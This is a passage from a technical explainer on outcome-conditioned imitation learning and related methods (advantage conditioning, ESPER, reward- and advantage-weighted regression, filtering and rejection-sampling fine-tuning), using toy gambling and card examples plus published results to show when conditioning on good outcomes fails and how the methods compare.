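Recent robotics work often conditions on advantages. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) uses them to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company first pretrains the model with advantage labels, then records it working on a task while people correct some of its mistakes. It labels these recordings with new advantage estimates, retrains the model on them, and can repeat the cycle. Robots running the trained model folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

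The review *Physical AI* (2026) describes advantage conditioning as an alternative to continuous policy updates, which require many trials and can make a robot's training unstable. With advantage conditioning, training happens between rounds of data collection, so engineers can test each new version before they use it.

A model may ignore the condition. Kumar and colleagues met this problem in 2019 and reduced it by multiplying a representation of the target into each layer of their network. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, found a newer form of it in robot models that receive "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of a written prompt. The phrase passes through the language part of the model before it reaches the part that generates movements, and by then it may have little effect. To measure this, they changed only the label and checked whether the predicted movement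 changed consistently.

*ALIGN* feeds the progress label into every layer of the part of the model that generates movements. It also changes how the labels are made. Earlier systems scored the robot's progress at two moments, subtracted the scores, and assigned a positive label if the difference passed a threshold. A small error near the threshold could therefore reverse the label. In *ALIGN*, a classifier compares two video frames and predicts the label directly.

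The training data for each task combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained many mistakes and retries before succeeding. The robot stacked bowls in 90% of 30 trials and hung up keys in 57%, compared with 57% and 33% for the best earlier method of the same kind. Conditioning also trains on the frames that the classifier labels negative, which filtering would discard. The labels measure progress over a short stretch of video, so they can miss an action that slows the robot now but helps it later.

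*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) extends the Decision Transformer with a memory that the network updates while it acts. In simple memory tests, the network could use information from 20 times further back than its normal input reached.

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that condition on both a return and a cost, such as the number of unsafe events. A single model can then serve operators with different safety limits without retraining. But a model that matches its request treats a limit as a target. If an operator can accept a cost of up to 10, a cost of 3 is better still, yet the model will reproduce actions that accompanied a cost of 10. A request for a high return and a low cost is also unreliable if few recordings have both. Bai and colleagues therefore add a penalty for cost during training and give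 more weight to recordings that combine high returns with low costs.

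## When does asking for a good outcome produce a bad action?

An outcome-conditioned model reproduces the actions that accompanied the requested outcome in its training data, and some of those may be bad actions that happened to turn out well. The data may also link a good action to bad outcomes because the people who took it went on to make mistakes. The requested outcome may also be so rare that the model has little or nothing to imitate.

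### Luck

The highest return in the hundred decisions is 2, and a model asked for that return always gambles. It averages −1, compared with 0.1 for the plain clone.

The model correctly learns that everyone who got 2 had gambled. But the operator needs to know how often gambling leads to 2, which also depends on the five lost gambles. Those are labeled −4, so they don't affect which action the model outputs when 2 is requested. More data with the same proportions wouldn't help.

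*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a small gambling task. One action always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The training data comes from an agent that chose at random. One of the gambles averages −2.5 but returns 1 half the time, so it accounts for a third of the choices that returned 1. Requesting 1 is sensible, since it is the best achievable average, but a perfectly trained model given that request takes this gamble a third of the time and the safe action two-thirds of the time, earning an average of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5), or about −0.17.

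A small amount of chance can cause large losses. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one button always pays 0.99, and another has a 1% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. If the data contains equal numbers of presses of each button, a learner asked for a payoff of 1 always presses the second, which pays 0.01 on average.

Requesting 0.99 would solve that problem, but sometimes no request works. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 on 90% of plays, but the demonstrators choose it only 10% of the time and otherwise choose a machine that pays 1 on 10% of plays. Out of every 100 demonstrator plays, each machine produces 9 wins, so a model asked for a win chooses each machine half the time. It wins 50% of its plays, which is better than the demonstrators' 18% but far below the 90% it could get from the better machine.

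### Which outcomes a model can reliably produce

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition. Let z be the requested outcome, and suppose the model has learned the conditional probabilities in its data perfectly. It can then produce z reliably if, and only if,

p(next situation | history, action) = p(next situation | history, action, z)

at every step. The left side gives the real chances of each result. The right side gives the chances among only those runs that ended in z. If the two differ, the successful runs had help from chance, and the model can't count on the same help.

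In the hundred decisions, a gamble wins with probability ½, but among the runs that returned 2, that probability is 1. Because the two probabilities differ, the model can't reliably produce a return of 2. The safe action always returns 1, so the probability of getting that return is 1 in both cases, and the model can produce it every time.

When each action has a fixed result, repeating the actions that led to an outcome always produces that outcome again. According to Paster and colleagues, most standard tests of outcome-conditioned methods use simulated robots or Atari games, which involve little or no chance, so the tests hid the problem that chance causes.

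Russo points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) that writing text is also predictable in this sense. A solution to a maths problem that was correct once will be correct again. A conversation is less predictable, because the same message can get different replies.

### Removing luck from the label

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of similar behaviour:

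1. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and a second network uses the cluster as a clue when it predicts the next situation. The first network learns to make this clue useless for predicting what the world does, while keeping it useful for predicting what the agent does.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A conditioned model trains as usual, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

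In the hundred decisions, each cluster could contain one action. The lucky gambles would then be labeled with the gamble's average of −1, so asking for 1 would produce the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning on the gambling task and two games. Conservative Q-Learning is a value-based method, meaning it estimates the average return of each action. In Connect Four, the opponent left the rightmost column alone 20% of the time, and part of the data came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, the agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile. The highest possible average is 1 on every task, and the conditioned models' scores are for their best targets.

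| Task | Conditioned on the return | Value-based method | Conditioned on the expected return (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower figure for return conditioning in Connect Four, an average of 0.2, but ESPER scores higher by either figure. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning. With ESPER, the achieved returns moved closer to the requested ones.

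ESPER needs a network that predicts the world fairly well, and training two networks against each other is sensitive to the training settings. On the gambling task, agents did worse when their clusters still contained information about chance events, as the theorem implies.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) removes the effect of luck in a different way. Its model conditions on a learned code that describes the rest of the run. Training penalises the code for containing information about rewards or new situations beyond what the history and the latest action already provide. The code can therefore describe the agent's future actions but not their chance results. A separate network estimates the average return for each code. When the agent is run, the program samples many codes and picks the one with the highest estimate, so the operator doesn't have to choose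 a target.

This also avoids a weakness that Yang and colleagues see in ESPER, which can't distinguish between two behaviours with the same average return. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with the same average return, a model conditioned on that return might start left and then swerve right.

On the slot machine problem, Yang and colleagues' method came close to the best possible result with data from 1,000 plays. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent often slips sideways on ice. Their method did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data came mostly from a competent player. When most of the recorded moves were random, their method still learned a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning.

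### Requests for at least a certain return

An operator could instead ask for any return above a threshold. Russo studies this with a hundred options. Ninety-nine have volatile returns, mostly near 0 or 1, that average 0.5. The remaining option averages 0.9 with little variation. This reliable option exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a typical volatile one. But it exceeds 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the volatile one. A moderately high threshold therefore favours the reliable option, while a very high one favours the volatile options and lowers the average return.

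Russo also proves that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate if the model learns the conditional probabilities exactly. The gambling results are consistent with this. In the hundred decisions, requesting a return of 2 raises the share of decisions that return 2 from 5% to 50%. The model succeeds more often by the operator's definition, but the average return falls because that definition leaves out how much the gamble can lose.

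Russo describes a definition of success that agrees with the average return. Rescale the returns so that they run from 0 to 1, then randomly mark each run as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the hundred decisions, −4 becomes 0, 0 becomes 0.67, 1 becomes 0.83 and 2 becomes 1. Safe then succeeds 83% of the time, habit 67% and gamble 50%. Conditioning on success changes the proportions only slightly:

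| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 70% | 68% |
| Safe | 20% | 24% |
| Gamble | 10% | 7% |

The average return rises from 0.1 to 0.17. This definition is protected against luck, but one round of conditioning achieves little when the actions have similar success rates. For a single decision, Russo shows that

relative improvement = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²

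where each action counts in proportion to how often the demonstrators chose it. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. This failure is at least easy to detect, because the policy barely changes.

### Expecting somebody else's mistakes

A model can also avoid a good action because the people in its data didn't follow it with the actions needed to succeed. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who chooses a heart first wins half the time, whatever they choose next. Any other sequence loses.

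The best strategy is to choose three diamonds. Suppose, however, that the training data comes from random players. After a diamond, they choose two more only a quarter of the time, so they win 25% of the games they start with a diamond and 50% of those they start with a heart. Overall, they win 37.5%. By Bayes' rule, the share of winners who started with a diamond is

(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

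A model asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Whenever it does, it chooses two more diamonds, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Starting with a diamond would always win for this model, but it chooses the first card as if a random player were going to choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. A chess model trained on beginners' games could similarly avoid an opening that works only if followed by several accurate moves.

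The remedy is to let the conditioned model play, train a new model on its games, and condition that one on winning too:

| Policy | Chance of starting with a diamond | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| Conditioned once | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| Conditioned twice | 1/2 | 0.750 |
| Conditioned three times | 2/3 | 0.833 |
| Conditioned four times | 4/5 | 0.900 |

The first round makes the opening choice worse but greatly improves the later choices. From then on, everyone in the data who starts with a diamond wins, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so the odds of starting with a diamond double each round.

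Chance matters here too. A request for 1 can produce a heart only because a heart sometimes yields 1. If a heart always yielded exactly 0.5, the same request would produce three diamonds at once.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process produces an optimal policy if the original players sometimes took each action. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, cover a wider range of tasks and also estimate how long it takes. They show that the process finds the best policy that uses only actions the original players took.

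It can also be slow. With Russo's random labels, each round multiplies the odds of choosing safe over habit in the hundred decisions by only 1.25, so the model needs 27 rounds to choose safe 99% of the time. For longer tasks, Brun and Sun can guarantee only that the number of rounds grows as a power of the accuracy required, and that power can be arbitrarily large. Standard value-based planning needs far fewer rounds. However, Brun and Sun see slow change as an advantage because it makes learning more stable.

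Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, and then retrained it on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Asked to win | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Asked to win, retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 |
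| Asked to win, retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Most of the gain came from the first round. The model moved first in all the games used for retraining, but it also improved when it moved second. After two rounds, it still regularly lost points to an opponent that moved at random.

### Training for several goals at once

Retraining can make a model worse when the model has to learn several goals. Suppose a robot pushes a ball across a bumpy table towards two pockets. A left push puts the ball in the left pocket 60% of the time and in the right pocket 40% of the time, and a right push does the reverse. The robot already pushes towards whichever pocket an operator requests, so it succeeds 60% of the time.

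The robot now practises both goals equally often. It labels each push with the pocket the ball actually entered and clones its pushes under those labels. Half the pushes were to the left, and these produced 60% of the balls in the left pocket. After training, the robot therefore pushes left only 60% of the time when asked for the left pocket. The success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

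Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* by splitting the method into two steps. The averaging step mixes the data from all the goals, which discards the information about which goal each action served. The improvement step then favours the actions that more often led to the requested outcome. If the first step lowers performance more than the second raises it, the policy gets worse. In their example, which also has two goals, performance drops by about 13%, much as it does here. They prove that in some cases every further round makes the policy worse.

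An operator who cares about only one outcome can avoid averaging by requesting that outcome every time the agent collects data, as in the card game. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second clone on the mixed data without labels. For each goal, they divide the conditioned model's probabilities by the second clone's and use the ratios to adjust the old policy for that goal. For the left pocket, the ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a left push and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a right push. A robot that always pushed left for this pocket still does, and one that pushed left 80% of the time now does so 86% of the time.

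### Outcomes that are rare or missing in the data

If nobody in the data achieved the requested outcome, Bayes' rule gives 0/0. A request for an outcome of 3 in the hundred decisions therefore has no correct answer, but a trained network will still output an action.

Rare outcomes cause problems too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a limit on how far a conditioned model can fall short of its target, even with unlimited data:

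target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest chance at any step that an action has an unexpected result. From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the runs must reach the target, and the operator must subtract each reward from the target after the step that earns it.

For a task of 10 steps with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the runs reach the target. If only one run in a thousand does, the limit is about 100, which guarantees nothing because the total reward is at most 10. When surprises are about as common as successes, they may account for all the successes.

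With no chance involved, the limit is zero, but the model may still need an enormous amount of data. In another of their examples, the first decision leads to one of two branches. Each correct step earns a reward of 1 in the better branch and 0.5 in the other, but the demonstrators take the correct step a tenth of the time in the better branch and half the time in the other. In both branches, a wrong step ends all further reward for that run.

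Earning 3 takes three correct steps in a row in the better branch, which happens once in a thousand tries, and six in the worse branch, which happens once in 64, so asking for 3 favours the worse branch. Only asking for an outcome that the worse branch can't produce would favour the better one. In a task of about 20 steps, runs with such an outcome occur at most once in ten billion.

Value-based methods avoid this problem because they calculate the value of each step from the value of the next situation. They need the data to include each important step somewhere, but not all in one successful run.

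Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated navigation task. The goal gave a reward of 1 per step, and a larger ring around it gave −1. The data came from a random walk, which usually spent more time in the ring than at the goal, so even runs that reached the goal tended to have negative returns. The return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward instead increased gradually towards the goal, because the returns then showed which direction was better.

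### Joining parts of different runs

Return-conditioned models also struggle to combine parts of different runs, such as one traveller's walk to the station and the other's fast train in the earlier example. The only traveller who left home on foot took a slow train, so when asked for a fast journey, the model has no first step to copy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether a neural network could do this anyway. In their first dataset, some runs went up from the start without reaching the goal, while others began on the left and reached it. A simple conditioned network that received only the current position did almost as well as value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely. It also receives the earlier steps of the run, and no run that began at the start had reached the goal.

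The researchers then added a third group of runs, which went from the start to the right. The simple network now failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common direction, which happened to lead somewhere useful.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* offers a simple remedy that leaves the labels unchanged. In each situation, the operator's program looks up the best return that any recorded run achieved from there and requests it, rather than choosing one target and subtracting rewards from it. At home, it might request the time of the slow journey, which produces the walk, and at the station it would request the time of the fast train. The paper proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy that conditions on a single target in the usual way.

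The program can still choose the wrong first step. Suppose a third traveller cycled all the way and arrived sooner than the one who took the slow train. The best recorded journey from home is now by bicycle, so the program never gets to the station, even if walking there and taking the fast train would be quicker. The paper's multi-step version, which looks further ahead across different runs, can find the best policy the data supports.

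In large problems, a network has to estimate the best recorded return. One option is to train it to predict a high percentile of the returns, but this can fail if the percentile is too low. In a maze where 10% of the recorded runs reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th, which corresponds to a run that missed the goal, failed. When only 1% of runs reached the goal, the 99th percentile worked and the 90th failed.

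On nine datasets of simulated walking robots, this raised the average score of a simple conditioned network from 58 to 67 out of about 100, but raised a Decision Transformer's score only from 75 to 76. In the mid-sized mazes for a four-legged robot, where success requires joining runs, the simple network scored at most 0.5 with the new method and 0.2 without it, so the method's guarantee has not been enough to solve the hardest of these tasks.

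The remedy also conflicts with the need to avoid luck. In the hundred decisions, the 90th percentile of the returns is 1, and a method asked for that return chooses safe. The 99th percentile is 2, and a method asked for that gambles and earns −1 on average. The proof therefore can't extend to situations like this one, where the best recorded return depends on chance. A high percentile is necessary when good runs are rare, but it also selects rare lucky runs, and the returns alone don't show whether a run was good or lucky. Yang and colleagues' method has the opposite limitation. It removes luck but, as they acknowledge, can't join parts of different runs.

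## What do weighting and filtering the examples do instead?

Weighting and filtering use the recorded outcomes only during training, to decide how much each example counts. The finished model takes the same input as a plain imitation learner, so nobody has to give it a target outcome. Outcome conditioning, by contrast, adds the outcome to the model's input and relies on an operator to request a sensible one.

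### One formula for both methods

Weighted imitation multiplies each example's part of the cloning loss by a weight w:

loss(π) = − average of w × log π(a|s)

An example with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three identical examples with a weight of 1. In each situation, the total weight behind an action is therefore proportional to how often the demonstrators chose it, multiplied by the average weight of those examples. A sufficiently flexible model minimises the loss by matching these totals:

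π(a|s) = β(a|s) × w(s,a) / Z(s)

In this formula, w(s,a) is the average weight of the examples of action a in situation s. Z(s) is the sum of β(a|s) × w(s,a) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Filtering gives a weight of 1 to every example that passes a test and 0 to the rest. Plain cloning gives every example a weight of 1. The methods differ only in how they turn outcomes into weights. If the demonstrators never took action a in state s, β(a|s) is 0 and stays 0 under any weighting.

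### Weighting by the return

The simplest weight is the return itself. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, trace the idea to Dayan and Hinton, who in 1997 adapted a statistical fitting method called expectation-maximisation to reinforcement learning. Peters and Schaal developed it into reward-weighted regression in 2007, for robot control tasks where the reward follows each action immediately. Other researchers soon extended it to longer tasks. The method repeats two steps:

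1. Run the current policy and record its actions and returns.
2. Fit a new policy to those actions by weighted cloning, with the returns as weights.

The returns must be positive because the method treats them like probabilities. The lowest return in the hundred decisions is −4, so we add 4 to each return. A habit decision then has a weight of 4, a safe decision 5, a winning gamble 6 and a losing gamble 0. The total weights are 280 for habit, 100 for safe and 30 for gamble, so the new policy chooses them 68%, 24% and 7% of the time. It earns 0.17 on average, up from 0.10. Russo's random success labels gave the same proportions, because keeping an example with a certain probability has the same average effect as giving it that weight.

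Štrupl and colleagues write each round as

new π(a|s) = old π(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected return in that situation across all the policy's actions. For a single decision, Russo's formula gives the relative improvement, with expected returns in place of success rates. In longer tasks, no situation's expected return ever falls, and it rises wherever the policy's actions differ in value.

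A policy that never gets worse could still stop short of the best one. Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that reward-weighted regression reaches the best policy. Each round multiplies the odds of a worse action against a better one by the ratio of their Q values. That ratio eventually stays below 1, so the worse action's probability shrinks towards zero. The proof makes several assumptions:

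- All rewards are positive, if necessary after adding a constant, and nothing else changes them.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- Every round uses fresh data from the current policy.
- The calculation uses exact expected returns, and the policy can take any form in each situation.

A neural network trained on a limited number of runs breaks the last assumption, and a fixed dataset breaks the one about fresh data.

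Learning can also be slow, especially when the added constant is large. If we add 10 to the returns instead of 4, the weights become more alike, and the first round raises the average only to 0.13. Dayan and Hinton had already observed this slowdown.

### Advantage-weighted regression

Exponential weights can change the policy much more in one round. They also stay positive whatever the returns are, so they don't need an added constant. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive them from a limit on how far the new policy may move away from the data:

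1. Look for the policy with the highest expected advantage, Σ π(a|s) × A(s,a), averaged over the situations in the data. A(s,a) is the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).
2. Require that KL(π‖β), the divergence of the new policy from the behaviour policy, averages no more than a chosen limit ε. The data is a poor guide to what would happen under a very different policy.
3. Turn the limit into a price by subtracting T × (KL(π‖β) − ε) from the expected advantage. T is the temperature, which Peng and colleagues write as β.
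4. At the maximum, A(s,a) − T × log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) has the same value for every action in a situation. Solving for the policy gives

π(a|s) = β(a|s) × exp(A(s,a)/T) / Z(s)

5. Fit a network to this policy by minimising the divergence from the target to the network. This is weighted cloning with w = exp(A/T).

A high temperature T heavily penalizes moving away from the data, so the resulting policy is close to a clone. As T approaches zero, the policy chooses only the action with the highest advantage. In principle, the limit ε determines T, but Peng and colleagues found that a fixed value also worked.

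The algorithm needs only two supervised fits per round. One network learns to predict the average return in each situation, and a second learns the policy from actions weighted by exp((return − predicted return)/T). A cap on the weights prevents a few examples from dominating training. The algorithm keeps data from earlier rounds, so β is a mixture of its recent policies. It can also run on a fixed dataset, where it amounts to cloning with more weight on actions that did better than average.

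### One return or the average return

The derivation uses the expected return of each action, but a recording contains only the return that happened to follow. This makes a large difference in the hundred decisions:

| Weights | Habit | Safe | Gamble | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (cloning) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Return plus 4 | 68% | 24% | 7% | 0.17 |
| Exponential, recorded returns, T = 1 | 43% | 34% | 23% | 0.11 |
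| Exponential, recorded returns, T = 0.5 | 14% | 30% | 56% | −0.26 |
| Exponential, expected returns, T = 1 | 55% | 42% | 3% | 0.40 |
| Exponential, expected returns, T = 0.5 | 32% | 67% | 1% | 0.67 |

With recorded returns at a temperature of 1, a winning gamble gets a weight of e² = 7.4 and a losing one gets almost 0. The average weight of a gamble is 3.7, more than the safe action's weight of e = 2.7. If we first average the gamble's returns to get −1 and then take the exponential, its weight is only 0.37. The exponential exaggerates high returns, so lucky runs outweigh unlucky ones. Linear weights don't have this problem. Adding 4 to each return gives the gamble weights of 6 and 0, and their average of 3 is its expected return plus 4.

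Štrupl and colleagues give a similar example. One option always pays 1, while another pays 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of two-thirds. If each example is weighted by 3 to the power of its return, the reliable option has a weight of 3 and the risky one has an average weight of 11/3, so the method ranks the risky one higher. This contradicts a claim by Peters and Schaal that a broad class of increasing transformations leaves the best policy unchanged.

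Repeating the weighting makes the error worse. If we run the policy again after each round and weight by recorded returns at a temperature of 1, the average return falls from 0.11 to 0.03 and then to −0.11. Eventually, the policy always gambles. More data per round would not help, because the average weights already favour gambling.

A higher temperature helps, since an exponential is nearly a straight line over a small range. Above a temperature of about 1.5, the safe action has a higher average weight than the gamble. At a temperature of 2, one round earns 0.16. To avoid favoring lucky gambles, the operator therefore has to either give up most of the speed of exponential weights or estimate the expected returns.

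Peng and colleagues replace some of the recorded future rewards with a learned prediction of their average, which removes some of the luck in later steps. This can't remove luck from the reward that immediately follows the action, so it would not help with a one-step gamble. A network that predicts the return of each action would help in that case, as long as its predictions were accurate.

When an action always has the same result, its recorded return equals its expected return. This is often roughly true when a program or another model scores a language model's complete reply. *Direct Advantage Regression* by He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applies exponential weights in this setting. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a judge model scores them, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the average for that prompt. A further factor reduces the weight of replies that the current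 model is much more likely to produce than the original model was, which limits how far the model can drift. If the judge's scores are noisy, however, exponential weights will favour replies that happened to score too high.

### What subtracting the average does

Within one situation, subtracting the average return has no effect on exponential weights, because

exp((return − V)/T) = exp(return/T) × exp(−V/T)

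The last factor is the same for every action in the situation, so it cancels when we divide by Z(s) and doesn't change the results in the table.

The subtraction matters when one network has to handle many situations. Suppose the temperature is 1 and a second situation offers the same three choices, but every return is 10 higher. Without the subtraction, each example from the richer situation counts e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much as the matching example from the poorer one. A model that can fit each situation separately still finds the right policy for both. A network with limited capacity will fit the richer situation and neglect the other, although the choice matters just as much in both. A chess network trained this way would mostly learn from positions the players were already winning.

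Linear weights have a milder version of the problem. Štrupl and colleagues show that errors in a situation count in proportion to the expected return there times how often the policy visits it. In the example, with 4 added to the returns, the situation with the higher expected return counts 14.1/4.1 = 3.4 times as much as the other. Subtracting the average from linear weights would make some of them negative, which breaks the method.

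Peng and colleagues found that removing the subtraction clearly hurt performance. On the simulated robot Hopper, reward-weighted regression scored 605 and advantage-weighted regression scored 3,405. For a simulated human doing a cartwheel, the scores were 0.03 and 0.78 out of 1, but both methods scored 0.86 on making a simulated dog trot. The subtraction doesn't explain the whole difference, because advantage-weighted regression also reuses data from earlier rounds, which the researchers found mattered too.

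### Keeping only the successes

Filtering is easier than weighting because it needs neither a temperature nor an estimate of the average. Keeping every decision that returned at least 1 leaves 20 safe decisions and 5 winning gambles. A clone trained on these chooses safe 80% of the time and gamble 20%, and earns 0.60 on average.

This is the same policy that a conditioned model learns for the request "at least 1". Under filtering, an action's average weight is the share of its examples that pass, so the shared formula becomes Bayes' rule with "pass" as the outcome. Russo's guarantee for conditioning on success therefore applies to filtering too. In this example, the share of decisions that pass rises from 25% to 90%. Filtering is also vulnerable to luck in the same way as conditioning, so a test that accepts only returns of 2 keeps only gambles.

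Applying the filter again to the 25 remaining decisions changes nothing, since they all pass. To improve further, the new policy has to act and produce fresh results, which include losses like those the first filter removed. Safe always passes and gamble passes half the time, so each fresh round doubles the odds of safe against gamble, from 4:1 to 8:1 and then 16:1. The average return rises to 0.78 and then 0.88.

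A filter can also reproduce exponential weights if it discards examples at random. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, point out that it has to keep each example with probability

exp((return − highest possible return)/T)

At a temperature of 1, filtering keeps every winning gamble, 37% of the safe decisions, 14% of the habits and almost none of the losing gambles. About 22 of the hundred decisions remain, in the proportions the table gives for recorded returns. At a temperature of 0.5, only about nine remain, so low temperatures waste most of the data.

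Developers often keep the best of several attempts instead, which guarantees a fixed number of examples. Anil and colleagues show that this too is equivalent to maximising a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. That reward depends on how an attempt ranks among the others. With more attempts, the selection is stricter and luck matters more. If we repeatedly draw four of the hundred decisions at random and clone the best of each four, the resulting model earns 0.31. With groups of 16, more than half of the winners are gambles, and the resulting model earns −0.13.

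Filtering and conditioning have the same ideal policy, but a conditioned model trains on all hundred decisions and a filtered one on 25. Filtering also changes how often each situation appears in the training data. If an agent succeeds at one problem nine times in ten and at another once in ten, the first supplies nine times as many examples. The problems where the agent most needs to improve then have the least influence on training, unless the developer limits the number of examples from each problem.

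### A model trained on its own successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning filters a language model's own outputs. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker, such as a set of software tests, marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then trains the model on the answers marked right, using the ordinary cloning loss.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe what this training aims for. Let y be an answer to a problem x, and let v(x,y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target is

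p(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × v(x,y) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model and Z(x) is the share of its answers that are right. Of all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, this one is closest to the original model, because it keeps the right answers in their original proportions.

Training on the filtered answers works like plain cloning, with those answers replacing the demonstrations. It therefore minimises the forward divergence, KL(p‖π), where p is the distribution of filtered answers and π is the model being trained. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model instead minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), with a slightly softened version of p as the target.

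The direction matters when a model can't match the target exactly. Suppose the original model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10%, and is wrong the other 60%. The target is then 75% algebra and 25% geometry. Compare two models that both miss it:

| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses algebra | Infinite | 0.29 |
| Wrong 5% of the time, otherwise matches the target | 0.05 | Infinite |

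The forward divergence heavily penalises a model for dropping a correct method, while the reverse divergence heavily penalises it for giving wrong answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, so it should preserve more variety but leave more mistakes than training that minimises the reverse divergence.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested how the direction of the divergence affects a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. They used 10,000 training problems and 200 test problems. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt from 55.3% to 70.0%. But it lowered the share solved within 256 attempts from 86.5% to 81.0%, so the model had lost some proofs it could previously find. A method close to the forward divergence raised the 256-attempt share to 88.5% but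 improved single attempts less than GRPO did. That method kept generating new proofs during training. The experiment did not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which learns from a fixed set of answers and can overfit to them.

### How selection reduces variety

The ideal target keeps every correct method, but a real training set may miss some. If the model in the example writes four answers to the problem, there is a 66% chance that none of them uses geometry. Training on such a set makes geometry less likely, so the next round is even less likely to include it. Training on other problems may preserve the method, since what a network learns from one problem can affect its answers to others.

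Graded rewards reduce variety even with unlimited samples. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* by Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studies image generators that repeatedly train on their own weighted outputs. If the model learns each round perfectly, then after N rounds

probability of an output ∝ original probability × wᴺ

Suppose two pictures start out equally likely, with weights of 1 and 0.9. After 20 rounds, the first is about eight times as likely as the second, and after 100 rounds, over 37,000 times. The model ends up producing only the output with the highest reward. We want this in the hundred decisions, where one action is best. It is a poor result for an image generator because users expect different pictures, and it is worse if the reward is only a rough measure of quality. Fan and colleagues prevent this collapse to a single output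 by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Another remedy is to filter out duplicates. For a model that designs molecules, Anil and colleagues accept only stable molecules and keep one copy of each structure, so a structure that appears ten times in a batch counts no more than one that appears once. In the maths example, keeping one copy of each method would give algebra and geometry equal weight whenever both appeared.

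### Good steps in failed runs

Filtering whole runs treats every step in a successful run as good and discards every step in a failed one, which loses a lot of data on hard tasks. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues worked with 25,000 recorded runs of a software agent, 61% of which had failed. They checked 20 runs by hand and found that even in failed runs, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes.

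The method gives each step its own weight. A second language model, the critic, labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful, without being told that the run failed. Harmful steps get a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1. The harmful steps remain in the text that the model being trained reads before later steps, so it can learn to recover from a bug that an earlier step introduced without learning to introduce it.

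Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on runs from a stronger model, so this is filtering of somebody else's behaviour instead of the model's own. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
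| 5,000 successful runs, and 5,000 failed runs without training on harmful steps | 32.2% |
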